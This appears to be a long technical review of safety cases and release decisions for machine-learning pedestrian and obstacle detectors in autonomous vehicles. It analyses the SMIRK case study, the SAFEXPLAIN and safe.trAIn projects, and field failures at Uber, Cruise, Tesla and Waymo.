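- **Release.** Every claim has adequate evidence and no serious defeater remains open. The approval covers only the tested version and the stated ODD.
- **Release in a narrower ODD.** The component fails only in conditions that the operator can recognise and avoid, and it passes on new data from the remaining ones. An operator can take the bus off the road at dusk, but cannot easily avoid a low sun that appears between two buildings.
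- **Release with a runtime monitor.** The monitor catches enough of the component's failures, and the bus can respond safely. If the component misses 8 pedestrians in 10,000 and the limit is 2, the monitor must catch at least three-quarters of the misses early enough for the bus to stop.
- **Retraining.** The team has a reasonable idea of what data or training would remove the fault. The new model then needs a new check.
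- **Rejection.** Several models have failed in the same way, or the camera cannot supply the necessary information. The team has to change the design, for example by adding lidar, or give up the function.

A monitor needs its own branch of the safety case. The template by Bloomfield and colleagues has separate guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. The branch should also include the results of testing the monitor and the component together.

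### Who signs, and how independent the assessor must be

The engineers who trained the model should confirm that the reports are accurate but should not approve the model's release. For the shuttle, the manufacturer's safety manager could sign the release, and the operator could sign a statement that it can enforce any restrictions. An independent assessor would sign a separate opinion on the safety case. If the law requires official approval, an authority makes the final decision.

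Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a similar division of work, mainly for generative AI, in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. Developers build the safety case, and a government body or accredited third party checks that it is complete and consistent and that the evidence is authentic. A registry keeps the approved versions so that others can trace later changes.

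In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) favour assessors from outside the teams that design, develop and deploy a system, because insiders may have a conflict of interest, but they note that outsiders may lack access to important information. They tried their assurance process on a tool for tagging business documents and another for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. The early results were positive, but neither tool resembles a vision component that controls brakes.

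The shuttle's assessor should not have helped build the component, should not report to the project manager, and should gain nothing from an early release. An outside firm does not automatically meet these conditions, because the manufacturer pays it and may hire it again. The assessor also needs the raw test results, the right to choose images and repeat tests, and enough knowledge of machine learning to question the answers. If the safety manager releases the shuttle against the assessor's advice, the safety case should include the objection and the manager's written reasons for overruling it.

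## What happened when teams carried out the whole check?

Researchers seldom get to see a complete safety case for a machine-learning component. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) provides one for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that protects pedestrians, along with its code, images and test results. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and the team warns that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle. But the team worked through every step from the hazard analysis to the verdict and published enough counts for readers to check the conclusions.

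### An emergency brake for an empty country road

SMIRK assists a human driver. When the car's radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a YOLOv5 detector looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, an anomaly detector checks whether the object resembles the training images. The software then applies plausibility rules, such as requiring a pedestrian to be on the ground. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes with full force.

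The hazard analysis covers two failures. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian may die, but the driver can still brake. Braking for something harmless, which the team calls ghost braking, can also be fatal, and the driver has no chance to prevent it. The team added the anomaly detector to reduce ghost braking. When the detector rejects an object, SMIRK leaves the braking to the driver.

For objects within four seconds of a collision, the component must:

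- identify pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%
- miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres
- produce at most one false positive per 1,000 images within 80 metres
- miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in no more than one of five successive images, in 99% of such sequences
- locate pedestrians within 80 metres to within 50 cm
- process at least 10 images per second

The limit of 80 metres fits the car's top speed of 70 km/h, because the car covers 78 metres in four seconds at that speed. The 93% figure has a weaker basis, because the team took it from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked that it worked for SMIRK, but did not derive it from a permitted accident rate.

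The component must also find upright pedestrians regardless of their pose, size and appearance. The team added the requirements on size and appearance after a formal inspection, in which reviewers from the partner organisations read the specification separately and then compared their findings.

The team deliberately kept the ODD narrow. The car drives on a single-lane asphalt road through green fields, in clear daytime weather, with the sun overhead, clean sensors and no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. Even for this ODD, the safety case needed 34 documents, datasets and other items of evidence.

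### A sealed test set with three people in it

The simulator's catalogue had eight human figures. The team sent each one on 616 scripted walks past a parked car, varying speed, direction and distance, and recorded ten images per second. It also recorded simple shapes that SMIRK should ignore. It then assigned each figure and shape to only one of three datasets.

| Dataset | Pedestrians | Shapes |
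|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, man in business clothes, woman in business casual clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual clothes | Sphere, cone |
| Sealed test | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

Engineers from the company Infotiv led the final test on the sealed images. They had not helped develop the model. Another company, Semcon, developed it with support from the Swedish research institute RISE.

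However, independent testers cannot make up for the small number of pedestrian figures. The sealed set's 202,712 pedestrian images come from 1,848 walks by only three figures. Even if the detector had worked perfectly on three randomly chosen figures, the 95% upper bound on the share of other figures it misses would be 63%. The result is therefore good evidence about how the detector handles different distances and walking directions, but weak evidence about how it handles people who look different.

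### The results against the requirements

The table gives the results on the sealed set, with the limits as the specification states them.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m, as a share of images | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m, as a share of images | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
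| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone exceeded the false-positive limit because it mistook shapes such as pyramids for people. The anomaly detector rejected all the shapes, but it also rejected some real pedestrians. This raised SMIRK's rate of repeated misses to 2.3%, above the 1% allowed by the specification's 99% requirement. Borg and colleagues count the requirement as met because they use a limit of 3% instead.

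The 94.4% looks close to its limit only because the team divided the correct detections by all 158,066 images, including 5,880 without a pedestrian. Recall was 98.0%.

SMIRK met the last two requirements easily. Its largest position error was 12.8 cm, and the slowest image took 51.6 milliseconds to process, about half the permitted time. The team measured this speed in the simulation, not on a car's own computer.

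Braking would have been correct for some of the detections counted as errors. After the anomaly detector rejected the shapes, 533 false positives remained across all distances. All of them were boxes on real people that overlapped too little with the labelled box. Of these, 507 were on children more than 80 metres away, who cover only a few pixels. The car should brake if such a child is on a collision course. One published example has an overlap (IoU) of only 0.3, probably because a single visible pixel below the pedestrian's arm made the labelled box much larger.

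Borg and colleagues found that newcomers struggled to understand how a detected pedestrian could be a false positive. The team spent a lot of time agreeing on the terms and recommends that other teams plan internal training for this.

### Which pedestrians SMIRK missed

The testers also measured eight slices. The table gives the recall for each, calculated from the published counts.

| Slice | Images with a pedestrian | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
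|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sealed set | 202,712 | 97.9% | 96.5% |
| Closer than 50 m | 86,856 | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| 50 to 80 m | 65,330 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Running | 56,846 | 98.7% | 96.7% |
| Walking | 145,866 | 97.6% | 96.5% |
| At the edge of the image | 1,031 | 84.0% | 78.1% |
| Men | 67,609 | 99.9% | 96.2% |
| Women | 67,569 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Children | 67,534 | 93.9% | 93.6% |

Recall is lowest for people at the edge of the image, who are just entering or leaving the camera's view. On its own, the detector missed 165 of them. It also missed 165 pedestrians closer than 50 metres, so these are probably the same images. Borg and colleagues expected this weakness because detectors often perform poorly on people who are only partly visible. They recorded it in a log of known errors.

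Children had the next lowest recall, so the team broke down their results by distance. With the anomaly detector, SMIRK detected 99.4% of the children within 80 metres and 76% of those farther away. The requirements only cover distances up to 80 metres, so the team concluded that SMIRK met them even for what they called its most troublesome slice.

The published counts point to a different problem closer to the car. The anomaly detector rejected 2,762 correct detections, all within 50 metres. Of these, 2,546 were in the men's slice, 203 in the children's and 13 in the women's. The only man in the sealed set is the construction worker. Every figure took the same walks, so the worker appears in roughly 29,000 images within 50 metres, and the anomaly detector rejected correct detections of him in about 9% of those. SMIRK's miss rate for him within 50 metres was therefore above the 7% that the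 specification allows for pedestrians in general.

Borg and colleagues do not discuss this result. It is directly relevant to a requirement the team added after the inspection, that SMIRK find pedestrians regardless of their appearance. The result is hard to see in the average of 3.2% because the other two figures were hardly affected.

### A monitor that fails at close range

The anomaly detector is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild images. It rebuilds familiar objects well and unfamiliar ones badly, so SMIRK rejects an object if the difference between the original and rebuilt images exceeds a threshold.

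The team first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This worked for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a pyramid on the road changed too little of the image to stand out. The team then tried several ways of cropping the image to the detected object. Stretching the contents of the detector's box to the average proportions of a pedestrian worked best.

Even then, the autoencoder could not reliably distinguish a cylinder from a pedestrian at close range. Borg and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which most pedestrians were farther away. They compared minimum distances of 10, 20 and 30 metres and decided to use the autoencoder only for objects at least 10 metres away.

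SMIRK also keeps rejecting any object it has rejected once, so an earlier rejection still applies in the last 10 metres. This rule makes sense in an ODD with only one object on the road. But if the autoencoder wrongly rejects the construction worker in one image, SMIRK will not brake for the worker later in that encounter. A miss rate of 9% per image could therefore lead to a higher miss rate per encounter.

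The SMIRK team could defend accepting more missed detections in return for less ghost braking, because a driver is watching the road. The hospital shuttle has no driver, so its team could not use a monitor that prevents braking in uncertain cases.

### Thirty-eight driving scenarios

The team next tested the whole system with a moving car. It listed the possible values of each scenario property, such as six figures, five walking directions and three ranges of car speed. This gave 2,430 possible scenarios with pedestrians and 324 with shapes. From these, a program selected 25 with pedestrians and 13 with shapes. The team then repeated all 38 with random changes of up to 10% in every numerical value.

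The program used pairwise testing, which aims to include every combination of two values, such as "child" and "running", at least once. The 25 scenarios are too few to do this, although Borg and colleagues state that they do. Six figures and five directions alone make 30 pairs, and each scenario can cover only one of them. The only scenario with a pedestrian coming straight towards the car ended in a collision.

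In all 25 pedestrian scenarios, SMIRK braked at the first possible image. It never braked for a shape, and the team recorded a pass for every randomly varied repeat. The car hit the pedestrian in two of the original scenarios:

- A woman started 20 metres ahead and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 m/s. The car hit her at 15.99 m/s.
- Another woman started 15 metres ahead and walked diagonally towards the car. The car slowed from 11 m/s to 3.11 m/s before hitting her.

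Borg and colleagues note that SMIRK "barely reduces the speed" in the first collision but do not give a reason. The car and the runner would meet after about a second. In the second collision, the car must have braked at an average of at least 3.7 m/s², and the same braking in the first would have reduced its speed by almost 4 m/s in that time. In a real readiness check, the team would have to find out whether the brakes responded late.

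Both collisions count as passes because the requirement is to start braking, and in some situations no car could stop in time. SMIRK started braking in all 25 scenarios, but the 95% upper bound on the share of scenarios in which it fails to brake is still 11%. The construction worker appears in only four of the 25 scenarios, so these tests cannot rule out the problem with the anomaly detector.

### How the team reached its verdict

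The independent testers concluded that the model met all its requirements on the sealed data. Three members of the project then met and decided that the whole system had passed the driving tests. They came from RISE and Semcon, which had developed the model, so their decision was less independent than the testers' conclusion.

The safety case rests on four claims: the requirements follow from the hazards, the data suit the requirements, independent tests show that the model meets them, and the anomaly detector handles unfamiliar objects. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK's machine-learning component is safe within its ODD. The published results support a narrower conclusion. SMIRK detects most simulated pedestrians on an empty road, but it exceeds its own limit on repeated misses, and its anomaly detector rejects one of the three test figures far too often. If this were a real release,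 the team should retrain the anomaly detector.

The simulation also limits what the results can show. The road contained only what the team had put there, so the detector saw very few kinds of harmless object. All pedestrians had one radar signature, and all shapes had another. Members of the team had earlier run similar scenarios in two simulators and got considerably different results.

The partner companies worried about liability and were very reluctant to put their names anywhere that might suggest responsibility for SMIRK. The project therefore removed most of the records showing which partner had contributed what, and Borg and colleagues accept that this weakens their study. A company releasing a real shuttle could not do the same, because an assessor needs to know who produced each piece of evidence.

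### SAFEXPLAIN: explanations throughout the lifecycle

SMIRK's safety case contains no explanations of the model's outputs. The partners in SAFEXPLAIN, a project that ran from 2022 to 2025, set out to include such explanations. They developed three case studies: a car that brakes for obstacles, a train that detects people and objects on the track, and a spacecraft that docks with a satellite.

A webinar listed by HiPEAC presents the project's approach to building explainability into the machine-learning lifecycle to support functional safety standards. RISE developed EXPLib, an open-source library, for this purpose. It collects explanation methods for image models and links their results to AI-FSM activities, so that an explanation becomes part of the record for a particular dataset or model.

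The hospital shuttle team could apply this differently in each phase. In data management, the team could look for groups of similar images that all contain a zebra crossing. In learning management, it could compare attribution maps from several candidate models. In inference management, it could check whether converting the model to run on the shuttle's computer has changed the maps.

Much of the software that SAFEXPLAIN released runs after deployment. Its toolkit DLLib, published in October 2025 (SAFEXPLAIN, 2025), looks for outliers in a model's inputs, outputs and internal values. It can also run a model on several slightly altered copies of an image. The results should be equivalent, so if the detector finds a pedestrian in the original but not in a slightly brighter copy, that is a reason to distrust the output. The toolkit also includes a simpler model, based on chosen image features,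 as an alternative to a deep detector.

SAFEXPLAIN first combined these parts in a small demonstrator, the Core Demo, built from what it calls "toy" examples from the three industries. According to insideHPC's *BSC's SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025), in the demo's design AI influences a decision but does not make it alone. Other software monitors for sensor faults and gradual changes in the data.

The spacecraft case uses the same principle, with a model that estimates the target satellite's position and orientation from camera images. AIODP's *Towards safely automating space mission operations* (2023) explains that this is difficult because the images are grey and generally low in resolution, the light varies, and the background may be dark space, the Earth or another object in orbit. In a live demonstration, the Italian company AIKO added sensor noise, delayed some images and disturbed the model.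 AIKO's *SAFEXPLAIN* reports that the system detected all of these anomalies while a safety module kept assessing whether docking was still feasible.

The demonstration shows that the parts work together, but AIKO does not state how many anomalies it introduced or how often the system raised a false alarm. If AIKO introduced ten anomalies and the system detected them all, the lower 95% bound on its detection rate would be 74%. AIKO also chose the anomalies, so the demonstration provides little evidence about faults that nobody expected.

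The car case ran in the driving simulator CARLA. SAFEXPLAIN's *DS3.1 Automotive Safety Demonstration* (2025) describes one program that detects lanes and objects, another that uses fixed rules to decide when to brake, and a third that monitors the quality of perception. A display shows the detections, warnings and state of the system. The project counts this display as support for explainability, but it does not show why the detector reported an object.

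In the railway case, IKERLAN replaced costly equipment with software that imitates its inputs and outputs. According to the AI-on-Demand Platform, the company hoped that explainability could also help a redundant safety system diagnose its own faults. *Alignment and complementarity between AI-FSM and ASPICE MLE* later compared the AI-FSM lifecycle with that of Automotive SPICE and found the two broadly compatible. That comparison covered the development process, not how many people on the track the detector misses.

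SAFEXPLAIN's main results are a development process, reusable software and working demonstrations. None of the accounts of its three cases gives a miss rate that an assessor could compare with a requirement, whereas Borg and colleagues give one for SMIRK.

### A driverless regional train

The German project safe.trAIn aimed to build a safety case for a driverless regional train on open track. Such a train needs new functions to replace the driver, such as detecting obstacles on the rails (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025, *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*). OVGU's *SafeTrAIn Project Finalized* reports that by April 2025 the project had developed and validated object detection systems, built virtual test environments and contributed to standards.

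*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) applies the project's method to one component, a model that labels each pixel of a camera image as track or not track. The method starts from a list of known weaknesses of machine learning. For each weakness, the team explains why it matters for the train, sets a goal, breaks the goal into verifiable requirements, and gathers evidence that the component meets them.

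Suppose the weakness is poor robustness to rain. The goal might be that the model still finds the track in rain, and the requirement might be that its IoU with the labelled track stays above 0.9 at a stated intensity of rain. The team would then test the model on images of rainy track. SMIRK's team instead started from what the brake had to do and derived requirements from that. A team could use both approaches, because a list of known weaknesses may reveal a requirement that the hazard analysis missed. Such a list might have prompted SMIRK's team to ask how often the anomaly detector rejects people in unusual clothes.

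### What the explanations changed

None of these accounts describes an explanation that changed a decision to release a model. SMIRK's team based its decision entirely on test results. For the sake of interpretability, it kept the evidence simple, choosing a basic measure of box overlap over more elaborate scores so that an assessor could follow the argument. In SAFEXPLAIN's docking demonstration, the diagnostics served as a runtime monitor, affecting what the spacecraft did during the approach. The safe.trAIn method calls for evidence against each weakness, and an explanation could contribute to that evidence, but the track detector example does not depend on one. Durand and colleagues did not need an explanation to suggest restricting Xwing's runway detector, since the simulation had already shown where it failed.

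An explanation might have helped with one problem in SMIRK. The counts show that the anomaly detector rejects the construction worker, but not why. The cause may be the work clothes, since everyone in the development data wears casual or business clothes. The team could map which parts of the worker the autoencoder rebuilds badly. If the clothes stand out, the team could change the figure's clothes in the simulator and count the rejections again. If rejections fall, the team should add people in work clothes to the training data. Otherwise, adding them would probably not solve the problem, and the team would have to look for another cause, such as the way the software stretches the image.

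## What have failures in service shown about checks made before release?

SMIRK ran only in a simulator, so nobody can compare its team's verdict with its performance on the road. Accident reports and recall filings allow that comparison for vehicles that have driven in traffic. Several failures that look like vision errors also involved prediction, planning or human supervision, and a better detector would not have prevented all of them.

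### Uber's test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) states that she was crossing the road outside a crosswalk, and its *Vehicle Automation Report* adds that she was walking a bicycle.

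The radar on a self-driving Uber SUV detected a pedestrian about 5.6 seconds before impact, according to NTSB findings reported by Fortune (2019). The software first classified her as a vehicle, then reclassified her several times and failed to predict that she would cross the SUV's lane. It did not identify a bicycle moving into the SUV's path until 1.2 seconds before the crash, according to WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019).

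The braking formula from Kaul and colleagues shows how much that delay mattered. At the impact speed of 39 mph (17.4 m/s) and with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, stopping for an obstacle 5.6 seconds away requires gentle braking at 1.6 m/s². If the obstacle is 1.2 seconds away, stopping requires 9.7 m/s², which is about the limit for a car on dry asphalt.

Perception failed only in part, because the sensors had detected something in the right place. A test that counted any detection as a success would have scored the system well on this encounter. Exposing the fault would have required a test that followed whole encounters with people crossing away from crosswalks, and checked that the system kept classifying each person correctly and predicted the right path.

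An attribution map might have shown why the class kept changing, for example because the bicycle dominated the image. The more basic fault was that Uber's design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. A reviewer could have found this without a map, by comparing the design with a list of things pedestrians do. The hospital shuttle's detector, by contrast, had learned its dependence on crossings from data.

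The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Uber crash was the operator's failure to watch the road while looking at a phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment as a contributing factor. A readiness check for a test vehicle therefore also has to assess whether the operator will intervene when needed.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over at up to 7.7 mph, according to Smart Cities Dive. She survived with serious injuries.

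Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Exponent concluded that the taxi could not have predicted the first accident, in which another car hit a pedestrian. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the taxi's sensors detected that collision, but that she dropped out of the lidar detector's view after the taxi hit her too. CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* lists three errors that led the taxi to drive on when it should have made an emergency stop: the system did not detect where she was, misidentified which part of the taxi had hit her, and had the taxi's position wrong.

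Perception failed after the impact, but an ordinary detection test would not have covered the situation. The shuttle's sample requirement, for instance, applies only to pedestrians who are 5 to 40 metres ahead and at least half visible. A person under the vehicle meets neither condition, so the test would not count the failure to detect her as a miss.

The shuttle needs a separate requirement for this case, such as staying still after any contact until a person confirms that nobody is underneath. The same rule should apply when the component loses track of someone close to the shuttle. The team can test both cases with a dummy. An attribution map wouldn't have helped much, because the evidence was no longer in the detector's view.

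Koopman (2024) analyses the collision using Exponent's technical report and a longer report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Cruise commissioned both, and the public version of Exponent's report is redacted, so outsiders cannot check every step. Not all of the failure was technical. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and Cruise acknowledges that one reason the DMV gave was the company's failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the collision.

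### Tesla's cameras in glare and fog

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone and requires an attentive driver. It includes a runtime monitor that should detect when the cameras' view has degraded and warn the driver. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into this monitor in October 2024.

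NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

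If these findings hold, the detector and its monitor failed at the same moment. Testing them together in fog and glare could have revealed this. An attribution map could show whether the detector still responded to any part of a car in the glare, which might help engineers choose between more training data and an additional sensor, but it would not show how far ahead the system can detect a car in fog.

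NHTSA upgraded the investigation in March 2026 and sent Tesla detailed questions in July. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks, among other things, for:

- the greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare
- the number of training, validation and test examples that show fog, glare or airborne dust
- the monitor's true and false positives and negatives, and the threshold behind them
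- the time from when an obstruction comes into view until the system recognises it, and from first detection until the driver gets an alert

A company that had written an inference requirements specification and tested against it would have most of these answers on file. NHTSA also asks whether changes that reduced needless braking caused more missed detections. Any change to a minimum score involves this trade-off.

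The answers were due by 12 August 2026. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation, which covered about 3.2 million vehicles, as still under way. It also reported that a Tesla had hit a parked police car at a freeway closure that month. The driver said FSD was on, but investigators had not confirmed this, so the crash is not yet evidence about the system's perception.

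### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, described three faults to the regulator, NHTSA, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). It fixes such faults with software or operational changes, so the cars do not return to a factory.

| Situation | What the cars did | Where the fault lay |
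|---|---|---|
| Stopped school bus | Stopped or slowed, then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing | Prediction and planning: the software calculated that the car was blocking the bus |
| Flooded road | Slowed after detecting the water but did not always stop | Response, after successful detection |
| Freeway construction zone | Drove past closure signs or between cones into closed lanes | Unsettled: recognition, priorities or both |

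The filing on construction zones covers 13 entries in April and May 2026. In the six Phoenix entries, the cars "did not recognize" ramp closure signs, which suggests a perception failure. Waymo attributes the seven in the San Francisco Bay Area to wrong priorities "and/or" a failure to recognise the zone.

Waymo's engineers can check the recordings to see whether the perception component reported the cones. If it did and the car still drove between them, the planning software was at fault, and explaining the detector's outputs would be a waste of time. If it did not, the engineers could make attribution maps for similar cones that it did detect, then edit those images to test what detection depends on.

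All seven Bay Area entries record events from a single day. Every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so one unusual closure can make many of them fail together. Counting these entries as seven independent failures would overstate how many kinds of closure cause failures, but a test with only a few closures could easily miss the problem.

Waymo updated the cars in June and resumed freeway service on 25 June, but the problem returned. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that three cars entered a closure on 5 November, and that another tried to pass police vehicles holding back traffic the next day. The DMV barred driverless Waymo cars from California's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*,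 the ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work.

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported the next day that the company was still working on a remedy for closed freeway lanes. The other recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view. As in the Cruise collision, the car had to account for a person who was no longer in its sensors' view, which a test that scores each image separately would not cover.

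### What an overall safety record can show

These failures should be weighed against a large amount of uneventful driving. Waymo compared more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 with human driving, in an analysis that Fortune covered in November 2026. The company calculates that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes, and it also reports 95% fewer serious crashes.

Waymo produced these figures itself, and they depend on how well the human comparison matches the roads and conditions where its taxis drive. Even so, an 82% difference over that distance is substantial evidence that the whole service injures fewer people than human drivers would. Replacing the taxis with human drivers because of a recall could therefore cause more injuries than it prevents.

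The driving record provides much less evidence about a single component. The vision component can miss an object without causing a crash if another sensor detects it, the planner is cautious, or another driver brakes. The miles were also driven with many software versions, so most of them are not evidence about the newest version.

An injury count can also miss a serious fault. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or from the closed-lane events behind the November recall, so neither changed its crash rate. Suppose that, over the same distance, human drivers would have caused 100 injury crashes, one involving a road worker, while driverless cars caused 18, three involving road workers. The total would be 82% lower, but the risk to road workers would have tripled. The shuttle's team should judge the service by its overall record and the detector by its test results for each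 hazard.

### Why a passed check expires

A readiness check applies to one version of the software, with particular sensors, in particular surroundings. The school-bus fault shows how a change elsewhere in the software can undermine an earlier result. Waymo's cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and emergency vehicles. The fault appeared only with the release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Given different predictions, the older features made the cars drive on. A team that retested only the new prediction software could have missed the fault, because it appeared in how the older features used the predictions.

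Changing a sensor can make existing test images unrepresentative of what the detector receives, even if the model stays the same. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and NHTSA is asking for any tests in poor visibility from before and after the change. If the shuttle received a new camera with a wider lens, a pedestrian 40 metres away would cover fewer pixels than in the old test images, so the team would have to record new ones.

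The surroundings can also change while the software stays the same, for example if the hospital gives its porters dark green uniforms. The team should therefore list in advance the changes that trigger a new check, including new uniforms, roadworks and a new bus route.

### Checking an updated model

Suppose the shuttle's team retrains the detector with more night images and runs both versions on the same 10,000 encounters.

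| | New version detects the pedestrian | New version misses the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Old version detected the pedestrian | 9,865 | 35 |
| Old version missed the pedestrian | 75 | 25 |

The share of pedestrians detected has risen from 99.0% to 99.4%. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance, because if the versions were equally good, each would detect the pedestrian in about half of the 110 encounters on which they disagree. But the new version misses 35 people whom the old one detected, which engineers call regressions.

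If 30 of the 35 are among the test's 300 wheelchair users, and the old version detected 297 of those 300, recall for wheelchair users has dropped from 99% to 89%. As with model conversion, the overall figure doesn't show this drop. It can happen because training adjusts the same learned numbers for every kind of image, so changes that improve detection at night may worsen detection of wheelchair users.

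The team therefore needs a limit on regressions as well as on total misses. It could block the update if any regression would have forced the shuttle into an emergency stop, and require an explanation for the others. The team has to settle what counts as a regression before it compares the two versions. NHTSA asked Tesla how it defines "regressions", whether the definition has changed, and how it compares versions.

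Teams should make every past failure a permanent test, and test on new encounters that the developers have not seen. They can reuse their hazard analysis and checked labels, but not their timing measurements or attribution maps.

Before the new version controls the brakes, it can run on the shuttle in shadow mode while the old version still drives. Engineers then review the encounters where the two disagree. This reveals many regressions safely, but it doesn't reveal people whom both versions miss.

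A gradual release limits the harm from remaining faults, but it may not reveal rare ones. If a fault appears in one school-bus encounter in 1,000 and the first few cars meet 300 buses, the fault has a 74% chance of never appearing. Waymo's August release reached most of its fleet in mid-September 2025, and the first event that the company later traced to its school-bus fault happened on 22 September.

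### From the road back to the requirements

Waymo found that event through its own monitoring. Its engineers investigated a rise in such events in October and began installing a correction on 5 November, about six weeks after the first event. Tesla began developing an update to its visibility monitor in June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash in NHTSA's investigation. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labels had prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

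The team must then turn a failure into a testable requirement. Suppose a car enters a closed freeway lane at 65 mph, or 29 m/s. With a reaction time of one second and comfortable braking at 3 m/s², it needs 29 + 29² / (2 × 3), or about 170 metres, to stop. The perception component must report the closure at least 170 metres before the first cone that blocks the lane, by day and at night. A separate requirement would be that the planning software stops the car or changes lanes when it receives that report. If another car enters a closure, the team will be able to tell from the recordings which requirement it broke.

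A company that corrects a fault after release needs evidence that the correction worked. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining Waymo's remedy for cars that illegally passed stopped school buses, because most of the violations known to the agency happened after Waymo had installed the remedy. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). That is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone sees and reports it. The number of violations per stopped bus encountered is a better measure. If cars wrongly passed one bus in 500 before a correction, the company would need about 1,500 encounters without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen.

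Missed pedestrians are harder to count, because a miss that causes no collision may go unnoticed. If the shuttle's detector misses someone who then steps back onto the pavement, the shuttle logs no pedestrian. The team should therefore have people regularly review a random sample of recordings, including hours in which the shuttle reported nothing unusual.
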